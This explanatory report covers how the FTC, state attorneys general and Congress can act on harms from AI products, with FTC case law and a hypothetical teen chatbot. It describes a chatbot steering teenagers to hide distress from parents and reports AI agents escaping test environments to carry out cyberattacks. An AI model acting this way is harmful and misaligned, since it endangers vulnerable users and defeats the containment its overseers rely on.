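# Who can act on harms from AI products in the United States: the FTC, state attorneys general and Congress

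## Who can act when an AI product harms people in the United States?

When an AI product harms people in the United States, three kinds of public authority can respond across most of the economy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces a similar ban in state law. Congress writes federal statutes and can question companies and agencies in public. All three can investigate the same conduct at the same time. The country has no general AI regulator, no federal agency approves chatbots before release, and no single statute sets out an AI company's duties to its users.

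Congress has passed few laws specifically about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that used the term, of which fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of bills, listed one as enacted by August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which addresses intimate images published without the subject's consent.

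Most action against AI companies rests on consumer protection law that legislators wrote long before chatbots. The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices dates from 1938, and most of the state versions date from the 1960s and 1970s. Their wording is broad enough to cover new technology, and the trade group ACT argues in *Mapping Existing Laws to AI Outline* that existing law already creates enforceable duties for AI developers. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) agree that the state statutes probably apply. But they object that these laws require no audit, no disclosure of training data and no assessment of risk before launch, so there may be no enforcement until someone has suffered harm. The federal ban is a partial exception because it also covers practices *likely* to mislead or injure, so the FTC can sue before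 anyone gets hurt. But the FTC has to find out about the practice first, and the general ban doesn't require a company to show anyone its safety tests before it starts selling.

States have begun to add their own AI laws. By August 2026, more than ten had laws on chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), though most of those laws do not take effect until 2027 or later.

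### Four separate powers

The FTC, state attorneys general and Congress hold different combinations of the powers to investigate a company, sue it, punish it and write the law it must follow.

| | Investigate | Sue | Punish | Make law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Yes, with compulsory demands | Yes, before its own judge or in federal court | Only through a court, and rarely for a first breach of the general ban | Can write rules, by a demanding procedure |
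| State attorney general | Yes, usually with compulsory demands | Yes, usually in state court | Through a court, often for a first breach | Rarely; the state legislature does |
| Congress | Yes, by letter, hearing and subpoena | No consumer protection suits | Cannot fine a company for harming consumers | Yes |

An investigation usually begins out of public view. Before filing a lawsuit, the FTC or an attorney general can require documents or testimony, mainly through a civil investigative demand. The FTC's version can also require written answers (FTC, 2025). Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately lets the agency order companies to file special reports, even when it isn't considering a case. In September 2025, the agency used that provision to ask seven companies how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called this a study. Congress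 was investigating the same subject that autumn, with a Senate subcommittee hearing on chatbot harms in September and a House subcommittee hearing in November. Congress can investigate without suspecting lawbreaking, but it cannot issue a judgment against a company based on what it learns.

To sue, the FTC must have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or has broken it. It can then bring the case before an administrative law judge inside the agency or, in some circumstances, go straight to a federal court. An attorney general sues under the state's own consumer protection act. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits seeking court orders against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, that the FTC reportedly sent civil investigative demands for documents to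 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic the same day.

An enforcer can get a few standard remedies at the end of a case. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Restitution is money returned to the consumers who were harmed. A civil penalty is money the company pays to the government as punishment, usually set per violation. Many cases end earlier in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting fault. Before the FTC makes a consent order final, it publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days. A company that later breaks the final order is liable for a civil penalty for each violation.

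The FTC and the states differ most in their power to obtain penalties. The FTC must ask a federal court to fine a company. Under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, it can seek a fine mainly when a company has broken an existing order or a specific rule, or knew that the agency had already ruled the same practice unlawful in a litigated case. A company that deceives people for the first time may therefore face new obligations but no penalty. State laws often allow a penalty for the first violation. The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, the deletion of data and injunctions that could halt the testing of advanced AI until the company has certain safeguards. Florida, which sued separately, asked a court in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The courts may grant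 much less than the states have requested.

Only Congress can pass federal laws, and it can use them to override state law, which is called preemption. The FTC can write rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive, but only if it has reason to believe the practices are prevalent, and only after hearings with some right of cross-examination. State attorneys general mostly enforce laws passed by state legislatures, but some also write rules. For example, the law firm Proskauer reported that Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 to implement the state's AI Act.

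Congress may use its power more in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and two senators have plans for the new Congress, which has not yet met. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained in a letter that the Senate was moving too slowly on AI and suggested a select committee (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

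### A hypothetical chatbot

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers. In its staff's tests before launch, the chatbot encouraged simulated teenage users, after long conversations, to hide their distress from their parents. The company launched it anyway and kept the claim. A fifteen-year-old talks to the chatbot every night for several months and comes to serious harm. The company later leaves a database unsecured, and strangers can read thousands of stored conversations with names attached, including the teenager's.

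The company is invented, but its troubles resemble real ones. The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing. A 2024 wrongful death suit against Character.AI alleged that the service's chatbots, which play fictional characters, reinforced a child's suicidal thoughts. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 300,000 conversations with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaked in 2025, and that some contained names and passwords.

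In the hypothetical case, the safety slogan is the easiest to challenge. The company's own tests contradict it, so it could well count as deceptive, and neither the FTC nor most attorneys general would have to prove that the chatbot caused this teenager's injury. Releasing the product despite those test results might also count as an unfair practice, which requires actual or likely injury. The leak could be a further violation if the company failed to protect the conversations as it had promised or as the law required. The FTC could investigate all of this, and so could the attorney general of every state where the chatbot had users.

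Privacy law would give this family limited help. The United States has no comprehensive federal data privacy statute, and the federal law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13, so it doesn't protect a fifteen-year-old. At least 19 states have comprehensive privacy laws, so the teenager's rights over those conversations depend partly on where the family lives. Congress could call the chief executive to testify and could pass a law on chatbots for minors, but a new law would ordinarily govern only what companies do afterwards and would probably do nothing for this family.

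### Sector agencies and private lawsuits

Some federal agencies have authority over a particular kind of product, whether or not it contains AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on what the company says it is for. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's guide to the agency's 2026 guidance, warns makers of wellness products against claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers articles that people use at home, at school or in recreation. It clearly has authority over a talking toy with a chatbot inside, but its authority over an app alone is doubtful. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has authority when a company offers consumers a financial product or service, such as a loan. It told lenders in 2023 that there was "no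 special exemption for artificial intelligence" from the duty to explain why they refused credit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers motor vehicles and their equipment, including driving software. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the medical privacy law HIPAA, which applies when a health care provider or another covered body uses a chatbot to process patients' health information. The hypothetical chatbot probably falls outside the authority of all five agencies. If the company had advertised it as a treatment for depression, the FDA would have a claim to jurisdiction, and if a hospital had supplied it to patients, HHS might have one over the leak.

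The family can also sue for damages for their own loss. They normally have to prove that the company caused it, which is hard when a teenager's distress may have several causes. They cannot issue a civil investigative demand, so they usually see the company's internal tests only if a court lets the case reach the exchange of evidence. The company's terms of service may require private arbitration, and a settlement may be confidential. An attorney general, by contrast, does not have to show a personal injury, can obtain documents before filing, and can ask for an order that protects every user in the state.

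Some statutes don't let private plaintiffs sue. The FTC lists no enforcement role for them or for the states under the consumer protection provisions of the FTC Act. The family would have to rely on ordinary injury law, such as negligence or product liability, or on a state statute that lets individuals sue. Many state consumer protection acts allow this. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, so does SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots.

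Private suits also matter to public enforcers because they make facts public. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### When a remedy counts as effective

A remedy can be large and still do little. Five tests help to tell whether an outcome was effective:

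- Changed conduct. Did the company alter the product or practice that did the harm, and must it keep the change?
- Compensation. Did the people who were harmed receive anything?
- Deterrence. Would another company, looking at the result, expect the same behavior to cost more than it earns?
- Speed. Did the remedy arrive while it could still prevent harm?
- Compliance that outsiders can check. Can a regulator, an independent assessor or a court confirm that the company is doing what it agreed to do?

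Suppose the company pays a civil penalty of $100 million, four years after the first advertisement. If it takes in $10 billion a year, that is less than four days' revenue. The money goes to the government, so the family gets none of it. If no injunction or consent order comes with the payment, the company can leave the chatbot as it was, and outsiders have nothing to check. By then, many of the teenagers the penalty was meant to protect have grown up. The penalty might do something to deter a smaller rival, but even that depends on how much the rival hopes to earn.

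A smaller case could do better. Within a year, an order could require the company to withdraw the slogan, keep minors out until the chatbot passed specified tests, and send the results to an independent assessor. That order would meet the tests of changed conduct, speed and checkable compliance without any payment, but it would compensate nobody and might not deter other companies much.

A company's voluntary changes offer less protection than they appear to. Character.AI restricted minors' access to some features before it went bankrupt in October 2026. A coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that these limits were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them. Bankruptcy also weakens penalties and restitution, because the company can pay them only from its remaining assets.

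How well a regulator can check compliance depends on the wording of the order. The FTC says it monitors all its orders, but it can verify little if it receives only the company's own assurance of compliance. The tests can also conflict. A settlement may bring new safeguards within months, while a trial that shows a jury the company's internal tests may take years, and the chatbot can stay on sale during that time.

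## When does an AI product break the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices?

The federal ban, Section 5 of the FTC Act, has separate tests for deception and unfairness. Deception depends on what a company leads people to believe. A company can act unfairly without saying anything false, because the unfairness test looks at the injury its conduct causes.

### What the company told people

In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that it considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The agency doesn't have to find anyone who believed the claim.

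The hypothetical company's own tests contradicted its safety slogan, so it would probably argue about the word "safe". It could say that the word meant only that the chatbot refuses to produce sexual material, or that the slogan was ordinary sales talk. Both arguments look weak. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. The FTC doesn't act against exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but parents choosing a chatbot for a fifteen-year-old take safety seriously.

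When a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. In a 1964 case about toy advertising, it reasoned that children lack the age and experience to expect exaggeration. A warning deep in the terms of service would not necessarily stop a slogan from being deceptive, because the agency judges the overall impression and knows that many people never read the fine print. Materiality would be the easiest element to show, because the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers and treats safety information in much the same way.

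Suppose instead that the company had dropped the slogan and said nothing about its tests. Silence is deceptive only when it leaves people with a false impression, either from something the company did say or from what customers reasonably expect. The FTC accepts that a company may withhold some facts that buyers would find useful. But the FTC could still argue that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose. It is an open question whether that implied promise covers a chatbot's behavior after months of nightly conversation.

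### Injury that people cannot avoid

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, who must not be reasonably able to avoid the injury themselves, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh the injury.

This test is narrower than the one the FTC once used. Judge Thomas Ambro traced its history in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a federal appeals ruling from the Third Circuit on data security at hotels. In 1964 the FTC said it would also consider whether a practice was immoral or offended public policy. In the 1970s it controversially tried to use unfairness to regulate advertising to children, and Congress asked for clarification. The FTC dropped immorality as a separate ground in 1980, and Congress wrote the present test into the statute in 1994.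 Public policy can still count as evidence, but the FTC can't rest a case mainly on it. A general concern for children's welfare is therefore not enough without proof of injury.

Serious physical harm to a teenager would count as substantial injury. Distress alone might not, because the FTC said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. That limit is awkward for a product whose risks are largely psychological, although the FTC also said in the statement that risks to health and safety can make a practice unfair. The staff tests would be evidence of likely injury even before a real teenager was harmed. The company would reply that tests with simulated users prove little about real ones.

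On the second part, people can avoid only a risk that they know about. This weakens any argument by the company that the teenager was free to close the app and that the parents could have taken the phone away. The company told the family in its slogan that there was no risk, and the chatbot was steering the teenager away from the adults who might have stepped in.

The third part depends on what the company could have done instead. Suppose 2 million teenagers use the chatbot, it leads to serious harm for one in 50,000 of them each year, and a fix would prevent three quarters of those cases, or 30 a year. If the fix costs $3 million and makes the chatbot break off some harmless conversations, few judges would think those drawbacks outweigh 30 serious injuries. If the only fix is to shut out all 2 million teenagers, the company can count everything the others gain from the chatbot, and the FTC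 has a much harder case.

### How weak data security became unfair

Section 5 doesn't mention computers, but in 2005 the FTC began using it against companies whose poor security let hackers take consumers' data. Almost all the companies settled, though the hotel group Wyndham fought its case.

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card information from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The agency alleged that the company let hotels store card numbers in readable text and used no firewall at critical points in its network. The user name and password for remote access to one hotel's system were both "micros".

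Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The Third Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a company can be liable for a foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly, and that it would be hard to argue the second and third break-ins were unforeseeable. Wyndham also argued that Congress would not have needed newer statutes on particular kinds of data if the FTC already had a general power. The court answered that those statutes served other purposes, such as requiring the FTC to write rules or easing what it had to prove. Wyndham then warned that the agency would soon be suing supermarkets over banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket should not be immune if 619,000 customers had fallen on its peels.

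AI developers are most likely to repeat Wyndham's last argument, that the FTC had never told businesses which security measures the law required. The court held that the statute itself gave enough warning, because it calls for weighing the probability and size of the harm that consumers can't avoid at a given level of security against the costs to consumers of stronger security. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. By this reasoning, the lack of a federal rulebook for chatbots would not be a defense.

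The ruling has limits. It came before trial, so the judges took the FTC's allegations as true. They did not decide whether the complaint adequately set out every part of the unfairness test. The court also relied partly on Wyndham's privacy policy, because customers couldn't reasonably avoid the danger if the company had told them its security was good.

The hypothetical company could easily have foreseen that strangers would read the conversations it left unsecured. The FTC would have more trouble showing injury, because the teenager's loss might be humiliation rather than the money that Wyndham's customers lost. If the company had promised to protect the conversations, deception would be the simpler charge.

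### Cases about false claims

The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern what companies say their products can do. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the agency has cut back enforcement over the actual capabilities of AI products but still pursues companies that misrepresent them.

Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy for a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found 53 percent accuracy, and that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file four annual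 compliance reports, but the FTC announced no payment.

The FTC considers a claim deceptive if a company has no reasonable basis for making it, even if the claim later turns out to be true. By that standard, a chatbot maker that called its product safe without testing it would be deceiving people, even if it knew of no dangers.

More money was at stake in the case of Air AI, which sold business coaching, support services and licenses to resell them. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had deceived buyers since at least February 2023. Air AI claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff and that buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. The agency also accused it of withholding refunds from customers who qualified. The FTC brought the case under Section 5 and two existing rules, on telemarketing and on the sale of business opportunities.

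Air AI's operators settled with the FTC in March 2026. The order bans them from selling business opportunities and sets a judgment of $18 million. The FTC suspended all but $50,000 of it because they could not pay the full amount.

In the "Active Listening" cases, the advertised AI service did not really exist. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses they could target ads by listening to conversations near people's smart devices. According to the FTC, they were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, for the benefit of Cox's customers. The orders forbid the firms to misrepresent their marketing services, their use of voice data or people's consent to it. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the orders became final in August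 2026 and last 20 years, and that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The FTC added that the service would have broken Section 5 even if it had worked. The firms had claimed that people consented to the listening by accepting an app's mandatory terms of service, but the agency said that accepting such terms is not consent to recording inside the home. Nobody had to contest that view, because no recording took place. But it means the current FTC thinks a product can be unlawful even if it works and is advertised honestly.

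Settlements like these help predict what the agency will challenge, but they are weak precedents. The FTC's website listed just thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI in March 2026, according to *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the agency from the policy group TechFreedom. None appeared to have led to a decision on the merits by a court, the commissioners or the agency's own judge.

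### Rite Aid and the careless use of AI

In December 2023 the FTC applied the unfairness test to the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which had used AI facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees who trusted the alerts followed innocent shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of others or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

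According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality images, and had not tracked how often it was wrong. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

The reasoning resembles that in *Wyndham*. Rite Aid could have foreseen the harm and taken ordinary precautions against it, and shoppers could not protect themselves from a system that most of them didn't know about. The case therefore offers a model for the hypothetical chatbot, whose maker did run tests but ignored the results. But its authority is limited because the parties settled, and all three commissioners who approved the case were Democrats who have since left. Christopher Mufarrige, who now directs consumer protection at the FTC, said in a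 December 2025 agency announcement that it targets "fraud and tangible consumer harm." Searching an innocent shopper is a fairly tangible harm, so the present FTC might bring a similar case, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, over a feature that generated customer reviews. The case was part of Operation AI Comply, which Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes as a sweep against five businesses. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers, not that it had lied to those customers. It also alleged that offering a tool to generate numerous reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair in itself.

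The case for acting against Rytr's review generator was that hardly anyone has an honest reason to generate reviews in bulk. The FTC said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Under then-chair Lina Khan, the agency concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, Broadband Breakfast reported. Shoppers can rarely tell a fake review from a real one, so they can't easily avoid the harm. Rytr settled without a trial. The December 2024 order barred it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials, but did not restrict the rest of its writing assistant.

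Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be breaking the law, since someone could use any of their products to write a false advertisement. He thought the theory "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers".

A year later the dissent became the agency's position. Ferguson was now chairman, and in its July 2025 AI Action Plan the White House had told the FTC to check investigations begun under the previous administration for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC was also to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel those that imposed such a burden. It canceled the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, by a vote of 2–0. This was the first case in which the FTC acted on the White House's instruction, according to Inside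 Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Rytr had consented to the order, so neither side had a reason to defend the original case.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners accepted that supplying others with the means to deceive can break Section 5. They listed at least three situations in which it may:

- A supplier gives sellers marketing material that is itself deceptive.
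- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

They found none of these in the Rytr complaint. Rytr had written no deceptive marketing material for its customers. A person could use the tool honestly to draft a review and then edit it. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of false reviews, or even that anyone had published one.

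The commissioners said that the complaint's case for unfairness showed no likely injury and included no serious weighing of benefits, only an assertion that the service had little or no legitimate use.

The criticism of the first charge is hard to answer. If the FTC believed that Rytr knew what its heaviest users were doing, it should have said so and given its evidence. The rejection of the unfairness charge is less convincing. The statute covers likely injury, and a subscriber producing tens of thousands of reviews is at least some sign that injury is likely. The commissioners also counted the general benefits of new tools, although the original order had banned only one kind of service. Still, the FTC has to show that the benefits don't outweigh the harm, and in 2024 it had offered little evidence about them.

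The commissioners' point about innovation depended on their legal conclusion, because they called the burden on Rytr undue on the grounds that there was no violation for the order to correct. By the same reasoning, an order based on a well-supported claim of a violation should be safer, although the Action Plan still gives companies a reason to ask for a review.

### Harmful design after Rytr

The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). That would discourage cases based on speculation about misuse, but it would not rule out a case against the hypothetical chatbot, which injured its own user without any misuse by a third party. The company's staff had also seen the dangerous behavior before launch, while the Rytr complaint alleged no such knowledge.

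The FTC still brings cases against suppliers. In May 2026, five months after it canceled the Rytr order, it charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the means to deceive customers by providing misleading marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. An AI developer that supplies misleading safety claims for other businesses to repeat could face the same charge.

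In its defense, the company could still cite *Rytr* and argue that millions of teenagers use the chatbot harmlessly, that every new tool has risks, and that the FTC should not punish a product for what it might do. The agency's best answer would be specific evidence, such as the test results, complaints from families and the price of a fix that the company turned down. The current FTC has not yet taken a case against an AI company to a contested ruling on such evidence. Even in its 2026 proposed statement on AI accuracy, the agency treats design mainly as a question of what consumers were led to expect.

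For now, false marketing is a much safer basis for an FTC case. But a deception case may leave the harmful design in place. If the FTC challenged only the slogan "safe for teenagers," the company might comply by deleting it and keep selling the same chatbot to teenagers.

### Companies the FTC cannot reach

Both tests apply only to businesses within the FTC's jurisdiction. The U.S. Code excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, and common carriers such as telephone companies when they carry calls. Other regulators oversee most of these businesses, so a misleading chatbot on a bank's website is usually a matter for banking regulators or the CFPB.

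Most nonprofits are outside the FTC's jurisdiction for a different reason. The Act covers a corporation only if it carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. A trade association that brings its members financial benefits can meet that definition, but a genuine charity generally does not. If a charity offered the hypothetical chatbot as a free support service, the FTC probably could not sue the charity over either the slogan or the harm.

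These exclusions protect only the exempt organization. A for-profit developer that sold the chatbot to the charity or a bank would still be subject to both tests for its own claims and conduct. The hypothetical company is an ordinary business selling to the public, so none of the exclusions would apply to it.

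## What can the Federal Trade Commission make a company do?

The FTC can make a company hand over evidence before it accuses the company of anything. Getting the company to change its product takes longer, because the agency needs either the company's consent or a win in litigation. Getting money from it is often harder still, especially for a first violation.

### Demanding evidence

FTC staff can send a civil investigative demand only after the Commission has authorized the investigation and a commissioner has signed the demand. A company that objects usually has 20 days to ask the Commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually agree if the material is relevant and the burden of producing it is reasonable.

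The FTC could demand that the hypothetical chatbot company hand over the staff's test results, the emails about the launch and every draft of the safety slogan. It could also question the people who read the results and approved the launch. Its demands aren't limited to companies it might sue, so a charity outside the reach of Section 5 may still have to produce evidence about somebody else's product.

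### The study of companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, according to the FTC.

The agency asked how the companies develop and approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*. The companies also had to supply sample outputs on sensitive topics and statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*. They had to describe the safeguards they had tried for each age group. This material could help the FTC show how often a product causes harm and what it would have cost to prevent it, which are the hardest parts of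 an unfairness case.

The FTC has not yet published findings from the study. In June 2026, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year." He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the agency had picked only a few firms so that the report wouldn't be outdated when it came out. He wanted the findings to help legislators and to show the FTC what consumers expect from chatbots, and said he didn't "want to learn about the market through enforcement."

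Studying the market first should lead to better cases, but a user who was fifteen when the FTC sent the orders will be sixteen or seventeen when the report is due. Section 6(b) doesn't require the FTC to finish a study before it sues, so Ferguson is choosing to wait.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has moved faster on another set of AI risks. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents, systems that perform tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

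Accounts differ on when the investigation began. The agency told CBS News that it had opened the investigation in the summer. A senior official told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had begun it "a few weeks ago," and that this was before the incident at Hugging Face, an open-source platform (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). The official's two statements are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked the platform.

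The news came a day after the heads of several AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary, and the FTC Act still applies.

On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A spokesperson then confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

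The list could support both kinds of Section 5 case. If a company told customers that its agents were under control while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could allege deception. Unfairness looks harder to prove, because the FTC would have to connect the incidents Curi describes, in which unreleased models hacked websites, to substantial injury to consumers.

Constantin reports that the agency also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit AI research group in Berkeley. A request doesn't mean the agency suspects METR of wrongdoing.

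On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to a spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson didn't name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By early December, the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company.

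### From complaint to order

If the FTC takes a case to its own administrative law judge, the judge hears evidence and issues a decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, who also voted to bring the case. If the commissioners find a violation, they issue an order to stop it, and the company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review that order. The process can take years.

Going to federal court can be faster when the harm is continuing. Under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction. If the hypothetical chatbot were still telling teenagers to hide their distress, the FTC could ask the judge to order the company to keep teenagers off it until the case ended. The agency would need convincing evidence early, which is one reason the investigation matters.

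Most companies settle before any of this happens. An administrative consent order usually lasts 20 years, and the company gives up its right to challenge the order in court. In return, it avoids a trial and the publicity it would bring. The FTC can sometimes get settlement terms, including payments, that it could not easily have won from a judge.

The wording of an FTC order matters most when a company fights it, as LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, did. A LabMD employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive data security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

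In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order. The judges assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but they objected that the FTC had told the company to overhaul its security to a standard of reasonableness without telling it what to do or stop doing. If the agency later accused LabMD of lacking a particular safeguard, each side's expert would disagree about whether a reasonable program needed it, and the judge would have nothing in the order to settle the dispute.

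An order to "keep the chatbot reasonably safe for teenagers" would have the same defect. The order sketched earlier, which kept minors out until the chatbot passed specified tests, would stand up better, especially if it named the tests and made the company repeat them before each major update. But specific tests go out of date. A new version might pass all of them and still harm teenagers in a way nobody had thought to test.

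*LabMD* binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a chatbot maker with users nationwide could choose the Eleventh Circuit, which covers those three states.

### Getting money back for customers

For decades the FTC obtained refunds through Section 13(b), even though that section mentions only injunctions. Courts accepted the practice until a payday lender, Scott Tucker, challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Tucker. The justices reasoned that an injunction stops future conduct, while a refund makes up for past conduct. They added that the conditions Congress set for refunds in Section 19 of the Act would have little purpose if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

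Section 19 still lets the agency recover money for consumers in two ways. If a company has broken one of the FTC's consumer protection rules, the agency can go directly to court for refunds or damages. If the company has broken only the general ban in Section 5, the agency must first win a final administrative order, then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It must generally start the administrative case within three years of the conduct.

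Suppose 100,000 families each paid the hypothetical company $10 a month for six months, or $6 million in total, because they believed its slogan. The staff tests would be good evidence that the company knew the slogan was false, so the FTC would have a reasonable chance of getting refunds, although it might take years. The agency would have more trouble getting refunds if the company had advertised honestly but released a dangerous product, because careless design can be unfair without being dishonest.

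*AMG* limits the remedies available to the FTC in federal court, so the Supreme Court was too generous when it described the agency as able to "select its remedies freely" there in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a ruling on the president's control of the FTC.

### Why the first violation is usually free of penalties

Congress wrote Section 5 broadly, without listing the practices it banned, so the ban can cover chatbots. But a company may not know in advance that a new practice is illegal, so under the penalty system the first order serves as a warning.

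The reasoning makes sense for a new practice on which people could honestly disagree. It is much weaker for a company that advertises a product as safe after its own staff found that it wasn't, because the company should know without a government order that lying to customers is wrong.

The FTC can seek a penalty for a first offense in several situations:

- Children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA, covers online services that are directed at children under 13 or know that they are collecting a child's data. Companies need verifiable parental consent before they collect it. A 2025 update requires separate consent for targeted advertising and tightens limits on keeping data and sharing it with others, according to Bitdefender.
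- Trade rules. The FTC has rules on particular practices, including telemarketing, business opportunities, fake reviews and the impersonation of businesses or government. It can seek a penalty if a company knew, or should have known, that a rule banned its conduct.
- Subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, a court entered a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under this law, which the Supreme Court cited as evidence of the FTC's power.
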